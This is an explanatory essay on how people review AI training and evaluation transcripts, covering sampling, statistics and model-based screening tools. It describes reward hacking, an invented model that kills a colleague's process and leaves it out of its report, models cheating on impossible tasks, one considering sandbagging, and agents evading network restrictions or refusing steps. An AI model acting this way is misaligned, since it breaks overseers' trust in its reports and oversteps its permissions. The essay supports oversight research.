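# Human review of AI training and evaluation transcripts for character problems

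## What transcript review is and what scores leave out

Transcript review means reading transcripts of a language model's work in training, in tests or in everyday use to learn how the model tends to behave. A transcript is the full written record of one run: the instructions, the model's reasoning text (the thinking it writes out before and between actions, also called chain of thought), its tool calls, their results and the final answer. Developers and outside evaluators read transcripts because the usual measure of a model, the share of tasks it completes, shows little about how it completed them. The problems they look for include rigging code to pass its tests and taking drastic steps that nobody asked for.

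A large developer accumulates hundreds of thousands of transcripts, and in most published reviews a language model summarised or selected them before anyone read one.

### Training on graded tasks

Much of the material comes from reinforcement learning, which Barber and Denain describe in an article with the research group Epoch AI, drawing on the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and at firms that build training tasks. The model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, such as running code or clicking buttons. Each attempt at the task is called a training episode. A grader, typically a test suite or another language model with a marking scheme, scores the attempt, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make successful strategies more likely. In a common coding task, the model has to fix a bug in a code repository with failing tests, and the grader runs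 the tests at the end.

The algorithm learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task that every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. On a task that hard, the algorithm has only a few passing attempts to reinforce, and if one of them passed by a trick, training strengthens the trick.

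*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, explains that a test suite can mislead training by passing a wrong solution, which training then reinforces, or by failing a correct one, which training then penalises. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The paper treats it as a case of the first error, in which a wrong solution passes because the agent exploited a leak, for instance by fetching the correct patch from the internet. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently put robustness against reward hacking first among the qualities of a good task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a September survey by a research institute concerned with AI risk, describes agents that still hard-code answers to the tests or attack the tests themselves, sometimes against explicit instructions.

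### What the record contains

Evaluations work much like training, but without updating the model's weights. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide the log of an agent's evaluation into inputs, execution and outputs. An agent here is a model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps. The inputs are everything the agent had before it acted, including the task, the constraints and the list of tools. Execution is the loop of reasoning, action and result, which may run to thousands of steps. The outputs are the submission and its grading. Because graders make mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's own input, marking scheme and decision too.

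A gap in any of these can ruin a reading. A reviewer can't tell whether an agent broke a rule without seeing all the rules it was given. Small details matter too. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety benchmark whose error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later. The path revealed to the model that it was in a test. A model that recognizes it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently, and a reviewer who never sees the error message will not suspect that this has happened.

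The reasoning text is often the most useful part of a transcript, because intentions tend to appear there before the model acts on them. One researcher MIRI cites found an explicit written rationale in 72% of reward hacking episodes. Reviewers have to judge the other 28% by the actions alone.

### Dispositions and their look-alikes

The reviewer hopes to identify a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency a "propensity" and uses formulas to distinguish it from a capability. More capability always raises the chance of success, which is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's level, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply the chance changes with θ, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With a propensity, both too little and too much can spoil the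 result, so the chance of success is proportional to σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ)), which is high only while θ lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Initiative in a coding agent fits this pattern well, because an agent with too little stops at the first obstacle and one with too much forces its way past it.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted models from six families to show more or less of four propensities, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. The levels of these propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks held out from it. This gives some support to the idea that a tendency carries over between situations, although a tendency induced by a prompt may well be more uniform than one that developed in training.

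A model can show a bad disposition and still get a perfect score, as in this invented example. A model in training receives a billing program with a rounding bug, twelve tests, and instructions to edit only the billing code. It fixes the bug correctly. Eleven tests pass, but the twelfth hangs because another process on the machine has locked the test database. The model looks up the process and writes in its reasoning text that this is probably a colleague's data import, that it may still be running, and that ending it would release the lock. It ends the process, reruns the tests, and gets twelve passes. In its final message, the model reports only that it has fixed the rounding bug and that all tests pass, and the grader awards full marks.

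The code is fine, but ending the import was an overeager action, meaning a step beyond what the user asked for or allowed, taken to get the task done. The model's final message did not mention it. If the model had written code that gave the right totals only for the invoices in the tests, the fault would have been special-casing, which Anthropic reported in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One transcript does not establish that the model is disposed to act this way, and the reviewer must still rule out other explanations.

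It might be a capability failure. For example, the model may have meant to stop its own stalled test run and picked the wrong process number. In the invented case, the reviewer can rule this out by reading the reasoning text, but would have to guess without it.

The task might be broken. If its builder left the lock there by accident, the model had no permitted route to a twelfth pass, and a failing score would not have been evidence of poor skill. Such faults can be very common. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers under a written policy. Two language models judged whether failed runs had deserved to fail, and the researchers then checked each question by hand. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share that an agent got right in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

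A broken task does not excuse everything a model does, though, and its behaviour when stuck is informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's report on the model's testing and behaviour, describes a test using coding problems made impossible on purpose, where the model can either give up or cheat. Opus 4.6 cheated on 50% of them, according to an automatic classifier, and on 23% when the prompt asked it to point out infeasible tasks.

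The act might instead be a one-off error, since any model's behavior varies from run to run and is occasionally odd. Reviewers can check by repeating the task and trying others with different obstacles. If the same model also overrides file permissions and deletes lock files when they are in its way, the behavior starts to look like a disposition.

### Why a score misses such things

The grader in the billing example checked the end state of the code, which was correct. A builder could add a check that other processes are still running, but only after thinking that an agent might stop them. Kirgis and colleagues make much the same argument, that designers cannot foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find, in reply to the objection that benchmarks merely need better design.

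*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives some measure of how much passing runs can differ. It used a rule-based program, with no language model in the scoring, to compare 1,136 passing runs on a coding benchmark with other successful runs on the same tasks. In 10.7% of them, the agent had reached a working patch through a weak process, such as blind retries or skipped verification. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. These are faults of workmanship more than of character, but they too were missing from the pass mark.

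Kirgis and colleagues group the problems that outcome-only scoring hides into three threats to credible evaluation. They base this on a close reading of hundreds of agent logs and on reports from safety organisations.

*Internal validity* is the extent to which a score reflects the capability being tested. It failed when agents that were supposed to answer factual questions by researching them on the web found the benchmark's dataset in a public repository, noted in their reasoning that it was a benchmark for testing AI systems, and copied the answers.

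*External validity* is the link between capability and usefulness in practice. On the τ-Bench tasks that were sound, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same. But the researchers also used a language model to find runs in which a pushy customer had talked the agent into breaking airline policy, and they found that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

*Safety evaluation* concerns harmful or dangerous conduct that a good result hides. In one capability test, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning text that it was considering underperforming on purpose, but it then answered honestly, so its score was the same as if it had never considered it.

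The safety threat is closest to the subject of character, but how a behavior is classified depends on the question being asked. Kirgis and colleagues count reward hacking mainly under internal validity because it inflates scores, and they point out that hacking found almost entirely in failed runs raises little concern about overestimated capability. It still matters to a reviewer of character, because an agent that tried to cheat and failed has shown the same inclination as one that succeeded.

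Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that success by a dangerous route predicts something different from success by a safe one. They are answering the view that any success should count and that an unforeseen shortcut is itself a sign of ability. Their argument seems right. In the billing example, the import had no real consequences in the training sandbox, but in an office someone would have lost an afternoon to it.

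### Averages and rare severe acts

Developers score conduct as well as results. In Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6, one model probed another in invented scenarios, and a model then graded each transcript for traits such as deception or sycophancy. But the published figures are averages over about 2,400 investigations, and Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that such averages do not distinguish rare but severe behaviour from frequent but mild behaviour. In its example, a model that gives detailed guidance on chemical weapons a quarter of the time could get a similar middling score to one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party.

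Suppose a judge rates 1,000 transcripts from each of two hypothetical models for overeager action, on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (extreme).

| Rating | Model A: transcripts | Model B: transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 820 | 980 |
| 2 | 180 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |
| **Mean rating** | **1.18** | **1.18** |

Model A makes slightly larger edits than the user requested in 18% of its transcripts. Model B wipes a disk in 2% of its transcripts and behaves impeccably in the rest. Counting these cases is even more misleading than averaging them, because the prevalence of overeager action (the share of all transcripts in which it occurs) is nine times lower for Model B, even though Model B is more dangerous.

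Separating frequency from severity helps, and Anthropic prints histograms in an appendix for this purpose. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has a judge give each transcript one rating for how far the agent exceeded its mandate and another for how serious the consequences were. Someone still has to read the twenty transcripts from Model B to find out whether they have anything in common. When Anthropic tested its audit on models deliberately made dangerous, the researchers needed human review as well as the scores to tell some of the dangerous models from merely erratic ones.

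### Looking for the unexpected

Transcript reviews can be targeted or open-ended. A targeted review checks whether a transcript contains a fault that somebody has already described, such as the agent editing a protected file. The overeagerness study uses a separate, narrow judge for each behaviour it tries to provoke. An open-ended review looks for anything in the transcripts that nobody expected.

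Open-ended reading of transcripts often leads to a targeted question. Dubois and colleagues describe an evaluation of hacking skills on which a model did worse than expected. The low score looked like a lack of skill until they read some low-scoring transcripts by hand and found that the agent had declined key steps, often as "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. They then searched for phrases typical of refusals, but models refuse in too many different words for this to work, so they built a classifier with four defined grades of refusal.

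Models can help with open-ended review too, and developers do ask them to flag anything surprising. The reason to keep people involved is that recognising a surprise requires knowing what was supposed to happen, and much of that knowledge (what the task's builder intended, what a colleague would have put up with) is not in the transcript. Models also over-report. On τ-Bench Airline, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, while a manual check by Kirgis and colleagues found 25. Human checks are imperfect too, and a separate one by a team at Amazon disagreed with theirs on 9 of the 50 tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic had a Claude model write an overall assessment of Opus 4.6's character. Anthropic found the assessment largely fair but did not think Claude had the research skills to be an independent authority. Models have improved since, so that judgement is worth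 revisiting.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for structured behavioural tests of agents, makes a serious case against relying on human reading. It calls inspecting a small sample good practice but insufficient, because the method is unreliable, unsystematic and prone to confirmation bias. This is correct about estimates, since nobody should infer how common a behaviour is from thirty transcripts chosen because they looked interesting. The criticism applies less to discovery, because a single clear transcript is enough to establish that a model can end a colleague's process without disclosing it. Kirgis and colleagues accept that a small number of confirmed incidents may be all that a safety analysis needs. A structured test can then measure how often the behaviour occurs.

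Transcript review usually follows the same sequence. Reviewers sample transcripts, often from several snapshots (versions of the model saved at different points in training). A screening model (a language model that summarises, scores or flags transcripts) then cuts the sample down to what people can manage. People read what remains, along with some raw transcripts that the screening model did not pick. They test their apparent findings through reruns and by checking rival explanations, then report them, stating which steps people carried out and which they left to a model. The order can vary, and Dubois and colleagues advise reading some transcripts by hand before building any automatic screen.

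## Choosing which transcripts to read

If a reviewer reads 300 out of 300,000 transcripts, the choice of those 300 largely decides what the review can find. Real reviews work at roughly this scale. Anthropic used another model to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners in April 2026. Experts inspected "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts by hand over the whole assessment, which also covered tests and internal use.

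The right choice depends on what the reviewer wants to know. If a few confirmed cases of agents deleting databases are enough, Kirgis and colleagues advise designing the search to miss as little as possible, because a person can easily discard the false alarms. A reviewer who wants to know what causes the deletions has to control false alarms too. Samples that turn up many bad transcripts are usually poor for measuring how common they are, so most reviews need more than one kind of sample.

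### Random and stratified samples

In a uniform random sample, every transcript has the same chance of selection, so the share of bad transcripts in the sample is an unbiased estimate of their prevalence. Reviewers also learn what ordinary work looks like, and they can find problems that nobody thought to search for. But rare behaviours take a lot of reading to find. If a behaviour occurs in 0.05% of episodes, a reviewer has to read 2,000 transcripts on average to find one case.

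A random sample also tends to represent training environments in proportion to the number of episodes they supply. An environment here is the set-up that a group of tasks shares, such as the files, tools and grader. An environment that supplies half of all episodes fills about half the sample, and a small one may not appear at all.

Stratified sampling divides the transcripts into groups, called strata, and samples from each. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of the instruction files that people write for agents, the categories ranged from 5,266 distinct passages to about 247,000, so a simple random sample would have contained almost nothing from the rare ones. The study drew roughly equal numbers from each stratum and corrected for this when it estimated prevalence. Dubois and colleagues give the example of mental health crises, which might make up only 5% of a chatbot's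 conversations but deserve a much larger share of the reading.

For reinforcement learning, the obvious strata are the environment and the stage of training. Stage matters because a model may learn a trick halfway through training and lose it before the final snapshot. But fifty environments at five stages make 250 strata, so a reviewer with 300 transcripts would have only about one for each.

A stratified sample deliberately over-represents small groups, so the raw share of bad transcripts is not a reliable estimate of the overall share until the reviewer weights each group by its true size.

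### Following the reward

Reading the highest-scoring episodes is a natural way to look for reward hacking. But on a pass-or-fail task, thousands of episodes may tie for the top score, so the reviewer needs a second criterion. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the model may have taken a shortcut.

Reading a model's fastest successes first would probably have revealed copying early on Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent rewrites code that has been removed from a software library. The benchmark's builders had left the project's history in place, so an agent could look up the deleted code and copy it. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, reported the fault, and the maintainers removed the history. MiniMax-M2.5's score then fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds.

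A sample of top-scoring transcripts contains no failed hacks, and it includes misconduct that doesn't affect the reward only by chance. Low-scoring transcripts are therefore worth reading too. Kirgis and colleagues began their search for faulty tasks with those that had a success rate below 5% across all agents, and those that more capable agents failed relatively more often. Such tasks are often broken, and their transcripts also show what a model does when it can't succeed honestly. Dubois and colleagues add episodes that barely passed or failed, and tasks on which the score varied widely between attempts.

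During training, the reviewer can also look for sudden jumps in reward. If the pass rate in one environment rises from 10% to 70% between two snapshots, the model may have learned a skill or found a loophole. The best way to tell is to pick several tasks from that environment and, for each one, read an attempt from before the jump and an attempt from after it. The reviewer has to plot each environment separately, because an average over all of them can hide a jump in one.

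This method misses tricks that spread slowly and tricks the model learned in earlier training. It also produces false leads, because an engineer may have repaired the grader or removed hard tasks that week. The reviewer should therefore check the record of changes before reading any transcripts.

### Long runs, flags and clusters

*A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a short guide from the UK AI Security Institute, mentions length as one basis for choosing transcripts to read by hand. Long runs and runs with many retries are worth reading because they often contain an obstacle, and models tend to take overeager actions when they meet one. In internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked the access it needed or when an outage blocked it.

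Many of the longest runs, however, will only show a broken tool. Dubois and colleagues treat runs that end close to the step limit as a possible sign of faulty tooling or task design. Long transcripts also take longer to read, and a sample made up only of them misses quick misconduct, such as ending another user's process with one command. To save time, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts, or about five turns on either side of the moment of interest.

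Reviewers usually find the most bad cases per hour by reading transcripts flagged by a keyword search or a screening model. Keyword search costs almost nothing, and it works better than one might expect because agents tend to use the same phrases for similar things. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report on a system for analysing agent logs, calls this the "regularity of text", and the system keeps the full text of every step searchable for that reason.

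A flagged sample contains only the problems somebody thought to look for, and only the cases the flag caught. Anthropic's automated audit had a form of this problem. Some of its scenarios continued real sessions in which earlier models had behaved recklessly, so a new model that was just as reckless in different situations would look safer than it was. Anthropic pointed this out, but did not think the bias was large in this case. A team that reuses last year's keywords on this year's model runs the same risk.

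Clustering groups similar transcripts or steps so that a person can read a few from each group. In the simplest version of Dar's system, a program turns each step of a run into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. A standard algorithm then divides the steps into clusters, and a language model names each cluster based on a small sample of its members. This takes little enough computation to run on millions of steps, so it can give the reviewer an overview of far more steps than a person could read.

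The sample shows how varied the behaviour is, but not how often each kind occurs. Reading only a few steps per cluster can also miss rare behaviour. If 2% of the steps in a harmless-looking cluster are bad, a reviewer who reads five has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. Dar acknowledges that long text is hard to cluster, partly because steps may contain blocks of code unrelated to the behaviour of interest. The simple version also assigns each new step to the nearest existing cluster, so a trick that appears late in training may be put in an older cluster with a harmless label.

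Zhong and colleagues improve on plain clustering by comparing groups of runs, for example two models on the same benchmark. A language model first reduces each action to a short description that leaves out task details. Their program places these descriptions on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the average density of the other groups from the density of the group under review. It then proposes a reading order that favours actions more common in this group than in the others, while keeping the chosen points far apart on the map.

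The researchers tested several reading orders on three sets of agent runs with known cheating and measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of this group compared with others | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Most common actions first | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| As varied as possible | 11 | 149 | 40 |

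In the last row, choosing transcripts solely to be as different as possible was slower than reading at random, presumably because the reader spends time on harmless oddities.

Comparing groups worked very well here, but the conditions were favourable. The count started inside the group that was known to contain the cheating, and the cheating was common, at 1.1% of actions on ImpossibleBench and 2.0% on SWE-bench. Zhong and colleagues warn that a behaviour found in very few runs may not form a visible cluster. The method also loses much of its advantage if the misbehaviour is equally common in every group.

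### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share p of all episodes and a reviewer reads n of them, chosen at random. The chance that one episode does not show the behaviour is 1 − p. The chance that none of the n episodes shows it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of episodes, the number of randomly chosen episodes n that gives a 95% chance of including at least one case satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The table applies this formula to three rates that Anthropic published for the training of Mythos Preview: the share of episodes that a summarising tool flagged for escalating access (0.2%), the share with attempts to get around network restrictions (0.05%) and the share in which such an attempt succeeded (0.01%).

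| Prevalence | Random episodes for a 95% chance | Chance of seeing it in 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 1,500 | 33% |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2.0% |

A person reading 200 random episodes would probably have missed all three. Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the reader recognises the behaviour every time. If the reader notices only half the cases, the effective prevalence is p/2 and the required number of episodes doubles.

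Random human reading therefore cannot be the main way of finding behaviours this rare. Once a behaviour has been defined, one alternative is to generate examples of it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) sets the task of sampling probable transcripts from a model, given that they show a particular behaviour. A good solution would also help reviewers estimate how often the behaviour occurs. If they know how much more likely the sampler was than the model to produce each transcript, they can divide that transcript's weight by this factor, a technique known as importance sampling. The benchmark uses text patterns to recognise behaviours such as profanity or switching language. Overeager action has no such pattern, so this approach is still some way from replacing transcript review.

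### What it means to find nothing

The same formula shows what a reviewer may conclude from an empty result. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, worked this out for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. They look for the highest true rate that would still leave a chance α of seeing no cases. This means solving (1 − p)^n = α, which gives an upper limit of

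p = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 0.05, the result is a 95% upper confidence limit. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers find no cases in 200 random episodes, the prevalence could still be about 1.5%, or 15,000 cases in a training run of a million episodes.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule of three for samples larger than 30. It also advises readers who see the claim that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies to a transcript review, because the rule of three accounts only for chance in which transcripts are sampled, not for mistakes made in reading them.

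The rule also works within subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety. A reviewer can therefore apply it to a single environment, but the upper limit is often too high to be reassuring. Twenty clean episodes are too few for the approximation, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 14%.

### Why episodes from one environment count for less

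These formulas assume independent episodes. That assumption holds when the reviewer draws at random from the whole training run, but not when the reviewer reads many episodes from each of a few environments, which is often more convenient. Episodes from one environment share a grader, a set of tools and any loophole. If there is a loophole, many of the episodes may use it; otherwise none can. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes the same problem with animals on farms. Some of the variation comes from the farm and some from the animal, so a vet learns less about the country from twenty animals on one farm than from twenty animals from anywhere.

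Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of episodes from each environment and r is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike two episodes from the same environment are. r is 0 if they are no more alike than any other two episodes, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative.

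Suppose a reviewer reads 200 episodes, 20 from each of 10 environments, and the correlation r between episodes from the same environment is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 200 episodes provide about as much information as 200 / 6.7 ≈ 30 independent ones. If none of the 200 shows the behaviour, the upper limit on its prevalence is about 10%, rather than the 1.5% that 200 independent episodes would give.

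The value of r is the least certain part of this calculation. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20 in practice, so 0.3 is high by that standard. With r = 0.1, the 200 episodes would be worth about 69. For reward hacking, though, r could plausibly exceed 0.3, because episodes in one environment can share a bug in a test suite, and pupils in one seminar group share nothing quite like that. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that if all members of a cluster are identical, there is no advantage in measuring more than one. Ten environments would then count as ten episodes, however many the reviewer read. The value of r also differs between behaviours, and a reviewer can estimate it from a first batch of readings.

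The remedy is to read fewer episodes from each environment and cover more environments. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* reports that adding places to a national health survey was more efficient than examining more people in each place. With r still at 0.3, two episodes from each of 100 environments are worth about 154 independent ones, compared with 30 for the original design. The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts at a single task, which are likely to be even more alike.

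The one exception is when the ten environments are the only ones in the training run. They are then strata rather than a sample of environments, and the penalty largely disappears for claims about that run. It still applies to predictions about how the model will behave in new settings.

### Combining unequal samples

In most reviews, reviewers read a larger share of the suspicious transcripts than of the others, so the results need weighting. Reviewers can estimate the number of bad transcripts in each group by multiplying the group's size by the share of bad ones among those they read. Adding these estimates gives the total.

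Suppose a training run produces a million episodes, and a screening model marks 10,000 of them as suspicious. A reviewer reads 200 randomly chosen suspicious episodes and finds 20 bad ones. The reviewer also reads 200 of the other 990,000 and finds none.

| Group | Episodes | Read | Bad | Estimated bad episodes | Upper limit from the rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10,000 | 200 | 20 | 1,000 | – |
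| Other | 990,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 14,850 |

The estimate is 1,000 bad episodes in a million, or 0.1%. Pooling the readings would have given 20 in 400, or 5%, which is fifty times too high.

The same distortion appears on a smaller scale in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a study of machine translation from Pali. A panel of language models labeled 3,000 passages, with extra passages from the group most at risk of errors. The panel found major errors in 6.9% of the sample, but after weighting by the size of each group, the estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%.

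In the invented example, most of the uncertainty is about the episodes that looked harmless. Finding no bad cases among 200 is consistent with a rate as high as 1.5% in that group, which would mean 14,850 bad episodes out of 990,000, almost fifteen times the estimated total. The suspicious group is much less uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 660 to 1,490 bad episodes.

This affects how the reviewer should spend another 200 readings. If the reviewer reads 200 more transcripts from the suspicious group and the rate stays the same, they will find some twenty more bad cases and narrow the interval to about 740 to 1,330. If they read 200 more from the other group and again find nothing, the upper limit for that group falls by 7,425. Reading the second group is more informative, though it will probably feel like a waste of time. The reviewer would have to read 2,970 clean transcripts in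 total to bring that group's limit down to 1,000.

*From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), which searched for expressions of grievance with a scored word list, kept three separate samples for different purposes. Sentences with high scores showed how often the word list was right, and sentences with very low scores showed how much it missed. Only the random sample gave the prevalence of grievance directly, though the study also accepts a properly weighted stratified sample. Dubois and colleagues likewise tell reviewers to read transcripts that the automatic check did not flag.

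### A plan for 300 transcripts

A reviewer might have time to read 300 transcripts from a large training run with hundreds of environments and several saved snapshots, where a screening model has flagged about 1% of the episodes. The reviewer mainly wants to find problems, but also needs to make a defensible claim about how common they are. The split below is a judgement based on the arithmetic above, not an established standard.

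| Sample | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Uniform random | 100 |
| Small or high-stakes environments, spread over training | 50 |
| Flagged by a keyword or screening model | 50 |
| Highest reward, shortest successes first | 25 |
| Before and after a jump in reward | 20 |
| Longest or most retried | 20 |
| Clusters typical of the latest snapshot | 20 |
| Held back for follow-up | 15 |

The random sample, at 100 transcripts, is the largest because it is the only one that doesn't depend on anybody's guess about where trouble lies. It has an 87% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 2% of episodes, but only about a 5% chance of including one that occurs in 0.05%. If a behaviour doesn't appear in the sample, the upper limit on its rate is 3%. Doubling the sample would lower that limit to 1.5%, but the extra transcripts would replace most of the other samples. About 99 of the 100 transcripts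 will be unflagged, so reading them is also a way to check what the flag misses.

The 50 stratified transcripts should come from 50 different environments, since a second episode from the same environment adds less. The reviewer should favour environments that the random sample missed and those where a mistake would do serious harm outside training, such as tasks with network access or a copy of a production system. Rotating through early, middle and late snapshots covers the stages of training without multiplying the number of strata.

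The flagged sample will probably supply most of the confirmed cases. If one flagged transcript in ten has a real problem, a sample of 50 will contain about five that do. The reviewer should choose the sample at random from everything flagged, because a sample taken from the top of the list can't show how reliable the flag is.

The 25 high-reward episodes should all come from different tasks, since several attempts at one task are likely to repeat the same trick. The 20 transcripts around a jump are ten pairs, each with an early and a late attempt at the same task. If no environment shows a jump, the reviewer can read 20 more high-reward episodes instead.

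Long runs get only 20 places because each takes so long to read and many will turn out to involve broken tasks. The reviewer can read the beginning and end of each run and the turns around the main obstacle. Reading four transcripts from each of the five clusters that have grown most since an early snapshot should be enough to see what those clusters contain. A team with a good baseline model to compare against could reasonably give clusters a larger share.

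The last 15 transcripts are reserved for following leads. A reviewer who finds strange behavior will want to read other attempts at the same task and a few from similar environments, and will need time left to do so.

The reviewer should draw the random sample before looking at any results and label every transcript with the sample it came from. Whoever reads the transcripts should not see these labels. Dubois and colleagues recommend shuffling the order and hiding the automatic verdicts when people check a scanner, and both precautions are useful here. The prevalence estimate should use only the random and flagged samples, because the others were selected too unevenly.

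With a million episodes, five bad cases among the 50 flagged transcripts would again give an estimate of 1,000. Even if all 99 unflagged random transcripts were clean, there could be up to about 30,000 more bad cases among the unflagged episodes. If that uncertainty is unacceptable, the reviewer should read fewer targeted transcripts and more random ones, or use a model to screen far more unflagged episodes than a person could read.

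## Using models to screen more transcripts than people can read

A person who spent ten minutes on each of 300,000 transcripts would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Ten minutes is also a low estimate for agent transcripts. Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI systems, notes that one agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. If a token is about three quarters of a word and a person reads 240 words a minute, a transcript of 200,000 tokens takes more than ten hours to read. Readers can skim the file listings and program output that make up much of a long transcript, but even at ten times that speed, reading one would take about an hour.

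Reviewers therefore have a model screen the transcripts first. The main tools differ in what they show reviewers and what they discard. The discarded material deserves as much thought as the output, because reviewers will never see it.

### Clustering summaries

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to learn how people use its chatbot without having staff read their conversations. The system first extracts attributes, called "facets", from each conversation. A model identifies facets such as the topic or the language, but some, such as the number of turns, need no model. The system then clusters the conversations by one of the text facets and has a model title and summarise each cluster, much as Dar's system does with the steps of agent runs. Finally, it groups the clusters into broader ones, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen headings and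 work down to thousands of narrow ones.

Clio shows the analyst a map of clusters with their titles, summaries and sizes, and the analyst can colour the map by another facet, such as the share of refusals. The analyst does not see the conversations. To protect privacy, Clio also normally deletes clusters that cover too few accounts or conversations. Anthropic switches this rule off for safety investigations, in which a few authorised staff can trace a cluster back to accounts and read flagged conversations.

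A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Agent transcripts would cost more because they are much longer than chats, but the price would still be trivial compared with paying people for thousands of hours of reading.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial chats they had generated on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. The test measured sorting by topic, but a reviewer of a training run already knows the topic from the environment. It would be more useful to sort those transcripts by the model's conduct, such as what it did when it met an obstacle, and Clio may not be as accurate at that.

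Clio is best at finding patterns that look innocent in any single conversation, such as many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject. The equivalent in training would be a mild trick that recurs in hundreds of episodes. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviours, including a single extreme case, and that it can't prove that a pattern is absent.

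### Putting one question to every run

Docent, Transluce's tool for agent transcripts, lets the reviewer choose the question. *Analysis Plans*, part of the tool's documentation, explains the process. The reviewer describes what they want in plain language, and a coding agent writes a plan with two kinds of step. A query step selects transcripts by recorded facts such as the model, the environment or the reward. It uses no language model and gives the same result every time. A reading step asks a language model a written question, usually once for each transcript that the query returned. Reviewers can inspect and approve the reading steps before they run.

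In one example in the documentation, a small model describes any mistakes in each of 100 transcripts in a sentence or two. A query collects the answers, and a larger model sorts them into five to ten categories. The reviewer gets the categories and a table whose rows link back to the original runs. According to Transluce's *search and clustering*, the answers can also contain citations that open the transcript they refer to. These links are probably the most valuable part for a character review, since they let a person check a claim in a minute or two.

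The larger model receives only the short answers, so it misses anything the first question did not cover. A list of mistakes, for example, might leave out an agent that deliberately and competently ended a colleague's process.

Transluce warns that people easily recognise concepts such as cheating but struggle to describe them precisely, while models apply a rubric (a written description of what counts) literally. If the rubric covers only edits to test files, the model may miss an agent that replaced the program that runs the tests. A model asked how two transcripts differ also tends to report a difference whether or not a valid one exists, so Transluce recommends that reviewers measure each transcript separately and compare the numbers themselves.

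### Summaries of summaries

Recursive summarisation condenses long transcripts in stages. A program cuts a transcript into pieces, a model summarises each piece, and a model then summarises the summaries. Summaries of single runs can be combined in the same way to summarise an environment, and summaries of environments to summarise a whole training run. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues introduced the technique in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* as a way to monitor models that operate a computer, and described it as early research.

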